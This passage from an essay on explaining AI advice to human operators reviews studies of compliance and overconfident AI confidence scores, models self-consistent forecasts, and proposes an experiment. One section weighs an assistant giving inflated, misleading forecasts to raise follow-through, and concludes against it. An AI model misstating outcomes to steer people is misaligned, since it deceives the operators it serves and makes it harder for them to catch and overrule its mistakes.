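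An earlier adviser for ground robots estimated the long-term effects of an action in a simulation where the robots worked perfectly and needed no human help. Barr and colleagues considered this unrealistic for drones, so they took a small number of recordings of people doing the task, generated about 1,000 altered versions, and trained a model on them to predict long-term results. The model's inputs include how quickly the operator completes each kind of action. Their adviser may be the closest published work to an explanation module trained over many operators, although it ranks advice instead of explaining it.

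However, the people in the recordings had no adviser, so the model learned to predict what happens when an operator takes one suggestion and then carries on alone. Deploying the adviser changed that behaviour, and operators who had it changed the settings three times as often.

In one-off judgements, people agree with an AI even more often. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most also saw an answer from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The study's regression results imply that a typical participant who saw only this answer agreed with it about 88% of the time. But people without the AI were right 78% of the time, so many of those agreements would have happened anyway.

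In another experiment, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition. They made some assessments without help, which provided a comparison, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and written reasons for it. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post and so a weak source, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% when they didn't. If those figures are right, the advice removed a little under half of the disagreements.

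None of these figures measures p in the two-step example, the chance that someone who accepted the first recommendation also follows the second. The income estimates and competition entries were separate decisions, so there was no plan to abandon halfway. The drone missions did have lasting consequences, but we can't tell from a count of accepted suggestions whether operators kept to a plan.

### What explanations do to compliance

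An explanation can make people more likely to accept the step it explains without making them more likely to follow the later ones. In a group of operators with p = 0.2, for example, the first step is worth 1.8 points and the usual course is worth 2. If an explanation raises the share who accept the first step from 50% to 70% but doesn't change p, the group's average result falls from 1.90 to 1.86. Researchers who measured only compliance would count this explanation as a success.

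Behzad and colleagues compared several ways of telling people how reliable the AI was. One group saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and another saw how accurate it had been for similar individuals. Showing the confidence raised the odds of agreement by 35%, but this is a small change in probability, from about 88% to 91% for a typical participant.

Showing the AI's confidence changed when people agreed much more. When the AI was right, it doubled the odds of agreement. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the odds fell by about 40%, but when it was wrong and overconfident, they nearly tripled. Showing confidence still helped on balance. Participants who saw it got 82.5% of their answers right, compared with 79% for those who saw only the AI's answer. People evidently pay attention to the numbers that come with advice, so it matters more that those numbers are right. A forecast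 of 3 points for an operator who can expect 1.8 is overconfident in much the same way.

Written reasons can persuade people too. In the competition experiment, Lane and colleagues found that reasons made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendation on subjective criteria. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts. GPT-4 produced its reasons the same way it produced the recommendation, as plausible text, and they were not a record of how it had reached that recommendation.

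In two later analyses of the experiment, the reasons increased compliance without improving decisions, but the analyses differ on whether explained advice is better than none. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without reasons, did better than those who had no AI help, but the reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the analysis in which only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and the reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

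*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

Most of that research concerns single decisions. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in a game where each move affects the next. Twenty-eight people drove a simulated taxi for 12 steps while an AI recommended where to go. Each person played once with ADESSE's explanations and once with saliency maps, which show how much each input influenced the advice. To show drivers the plan behind a recommendation, ADESSE draws an arrow in every square of the city for what the AI would do there and labels the next few stops on the AI's own route.

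Drivers preferred ADESSE's explanations and took about a quarter less time to choose a move. They also earned more points (98.2 against 90.2), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often drivers followed the advice but don't report it. Both explanations described the same AI. Neither predicted what would happen if the driver left the AI's route, so the game doesn't show whether such a prediction would have helped.

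However, describing the AI's own behaviour can help people decide when to deviate. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, showed 160 people a summary of a self-driving car that drove well except in the left lane, then asked them in which of two traffic scenes they would take over. People made better choices when the clips in their summary had been selected to make the car's behaviour easy to predict. This supports the view that an explanation should describe the AI's own plan, at least for operators who have to spot its mistakes. But the participants never drove the car themselves, so the study did not test what happens after a takeover.

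Another experiment shows what might help a person who has already left the plan. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who could see a whole map wrote messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure. Another 150 people, who could see only the area around them, then used these messages to search for the treasure. Their paths averaged 25.1 steps when the message described what to do, such as "go up twice", and 33.8 when it didn't. Some messages also gave the goal's location, such as "top-left corner", which the paper calls value information. This differs from value in reinforcement learning, which means expected return.

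Raters gave messages with both the goal and instructions an average score of 64, compared with 62 for instructions alone and 25 for the goal alone. The difference between 64 and 62 could be chance, but it grew on difficult maps, where ratings of instructions alone fell. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the goal helps people recover after a mistake. One wrong turn can make every later instruction wrong, but somebody who knows where the treasure is can find another route. Similarly, an operator who refuses the generator change at 9:30 might benefit from knowing which line the 8:00 switching move was meant to protect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the message writers chose what to include, and those who gave instructions may have written better messages in other ways.

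None of these studies tests the continuation assumption directly. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same recommendation with forecasts based on different assumptions about their later decisions.

### A forecast that changes what it predicts

If an explanation changes behaviour, its forecast has to be right about the behaviour it causes. Machine learning researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes *performative*. Suppose that in the two-step example an operator is more likely to follow through when the explanation promises more. If it promises v points for the first step, the follow-through probability is

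p = 0.4 + 0.2(v − 2)

The first step is worth 1.5 + 1.5p, so its true value after a promise of v is

1.5 + 1.5[0.4 + 0.2(v − 2)] = 1.5 + 0.3v

| Promised value | Follow-through | True value | Promise minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.10 | −0.10 |
| 2.14 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.60 |

A promise is *self-consistent* if it is correct once the operator has heard it. Here this requires v = 1.5 + 0.3v, so v = 1.5/0.7, or about 2.14. One could instead promise 2 points, measure the operator's follow-through, and then report the result, 2.10. This would be close, but the new promise would slightly change the operator's behaviour again.

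Repeated measurement solves this problem. A designer who promises 3 will observe an average of 2.40. Promising 2.40 then gives an average of 2.22, and promising 2.22 gives 2.17. Each round leaves 30% of the previous error because an extra promised point raises the true value by only 0.3 points. If it raised the true value by more than a full point, the error would grow each round.

There may also be more than one self-consistent promise. For example, an operator might follow through with probability 0.9 when promised at least 2.5 points and 0.2 otherwise. Promises of 1.8 and 2.85 are then both correct, and the designer can choose the higher one without misleading anybody. But a system that starts with the lower promise may never reach the higher one, because an operator who hears 1.8 will mostly keep to the usual course.

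If high promises make the operator complacent, there may be no self-consistent promise. If the two probabilities in the last example are swapped, any promise below 2.5 leads to a true value of 2.85, and any promise of 2.5 or more leads to a true value of 1.8. Any single number would be wrong once the operator heard it, so the explanation would have to give a range or state its condition.

To calculate a self-consistent forecast, a designer needs to know how people respond to different promises. A log of past acceptances doesn't show this if the explanations were all of one kind. The designer could vary the promises in training exercises or simulate the reader. Zhou and colleagues had a language model turn each message into a plan for a simulated navigator, and scored the message by how well the navigator did. Real people took shorter paths with the higher-scoring messages. An explanation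 module could test candidate forecasts on a simulated operator in the same way, but the simulation would have to get the probabilities right as well as the ranking.

A self-consistent forecast can still be bad advice, as harmful self-fulfilling predictions in medicine show, so the operator has to compare it with the alternative.

### Whether a forecast may help by being wrong

In the table, the operator averages 2.40 points with the false promise of 3 and 2.14 with the accurate promise. A designer who cares only about results would seem to have a good reason to mislead. The false promise is also partly true, because anyone who takes both steps does get 3 points. If operators abandon good plans out of habit or impatience, an overly optimistic forecast might offset that mistake.

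An explanation can help without being informative. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points.

The same promise can harm an operator who responds to promises just as strongly but is less reliable to begin with, so that p = 0.1 + 0.2(v − 2). A promise of 3 raises this operator's follow-through to 0.3, which makes the first step worth 1.95 points, less than the usual 2. The self-consistent forecast for them is 1.5, which would rightly discourage them from taking that step. To mislead only the people who benefit, a designer would have to know how each operator responds, which is also what they would need to know to give each operator an accurate forecast.

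The benefit also may not last. If the first operator learns from experience that "3 points" means about 2.40, they will respond as if they had been told 2.40, and follow-through will drop to 0.48. The first step is then worth 2.22, and after further adjustment the value settles at 2.14, the same as with the honest forecast. By then the operator has also learned to discount the assistant's numbers, including the correct ones. This learning could be slow, because each attempt yields either 1.5 or 3 points and the average is hard to notice. In a rare emergency, the operator may never get enough experience to notice it.

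Persuasion also makes people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. This seems to have happened to the screeners who rejected good proposals because GPT-4 gave convincing reasons. A grid operator who knows about a maintenance crew that the software has no record of should refuse the advice, and an inflated forecast makes refusing harder.

The assistant may not need to mislead the operator. It could say "3 points if you take both steps, 1.5 if you stop halfway", which is true, still mentions the 3 points, and, unlike a bare promise, gives the operator a reason to finish. The assistant could repeat the reason at the second step, when the choice is between 2.5 points and 1. If this raises follow-through as much as the false promise does, the assistant won't have to choose between accuracy and persuasion.

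The main weakness of the conditional statement is that operators have to combine it with their own chance of following through, and they may do this badly. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher reports that people who use AI classifiers consistently fail to update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. An operator who overestimates their own reliability would accept the first step on the basis of a true explanation and end up worse off.

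### An experiment to compare the explanations

An experiment could settle much of this by giving people the same advice with different explanations. It could use a game built on the two-step example, in which the researchers know the value of every choice. They would randomly assign each participant to one of these groups:

| Group | What participants see before the first step |
|---|---|
| Advice only | The recommendation to take A2 |
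| AI's own plan | The recommendation and a forecast of 3 points |
| Plan with its condition | The recommendation, with 3 points for taking both steps and 1.5 for stopping halfway |
| Personal forecast | The recommendation and a self-consistent forecast for this participant |
| Changed advice | A recommendation to take A2 only if the personal forecast is above 2, with that forecast |

The last group has to receive different advice, because it tests the view that designers should fix the recommendation and not just the explanation.

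The game must give participants a reason to deviate, since almost anyone choosing between 2.5 points and 1 will take the 2.5. A distracting second task would work better than making the second step tedious, because a participant who skips tedious work worth only a few points may be making the right choice.

Before seeing any explanations, everyone would play practice rounds, some of which start in S2. Those rounds would measure follow-through even for people who usually refuse the first step. A separate pilot group would hear different promises, so that the researchers could estimate how follow-through responds to them and calculate the personal forecasts.

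The researchers would then measure forecast error, decision quality and the number of points earned. Forecast error is the difference between the promised points and the average that participants get after accepting the first step. For the conditional explanation, the researchers would calculate this error separately for each branch. Decision quality depends on whether participants accept the first step when their own follow-through makes it worthwhile and refuse it when it doesn't.

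To measure results among people who deviate, researchers should compare the groups by follow-through in the practice rounds. Looking only at those who deviated after seeing an explanation would be misleading, because the explanation affects who deviates. If the promise of 3 persuaded most of the waverers to finish, those who still deviated would be the least reliable people, and the explanation could look harmful even if it had helped.

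Guo and colleagues recommend working out in advance how much a decision-maker could gain from perfect use of the available information. In this game, that gain depends on who takes part. If follow-through probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, people who always accept the first step average 2.25 points, while people who know their own probability and choose perfectly average 2.33. If half of the participants always follow through and half never do, the averages are 2.25 and 2.50. With one scored decision per person, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and about 100 to detect the second. They should therefore recruit people, or design distractions, that make follow-through vary as much as possible.

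If participants who see both branches do as well as those who get a personal forecast, designers can state the condition without modelling each operator. If unreliable participants keep accepting the first step despite the stated condition, but refuse it when they see their own forecast, the modelling is worth the effort. If they lose points whichever explanation they see, and do well only when the advice changes, a better explanation is not enough. The game should also run for many rounds, so researchers can see whether the false promise stops working once people have experienced it.

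Professional operators would be harder to study. TenneT's GridOptions had only eight users when Viebahn and colleagues evaluated it, too few to divide into groups, so each operator would have to try several explanations in a training simulator, in different orders and on different grid problems. Even then, an operator who has seen what happens after stopping halfway may remember it when the next explanation leaves it out.
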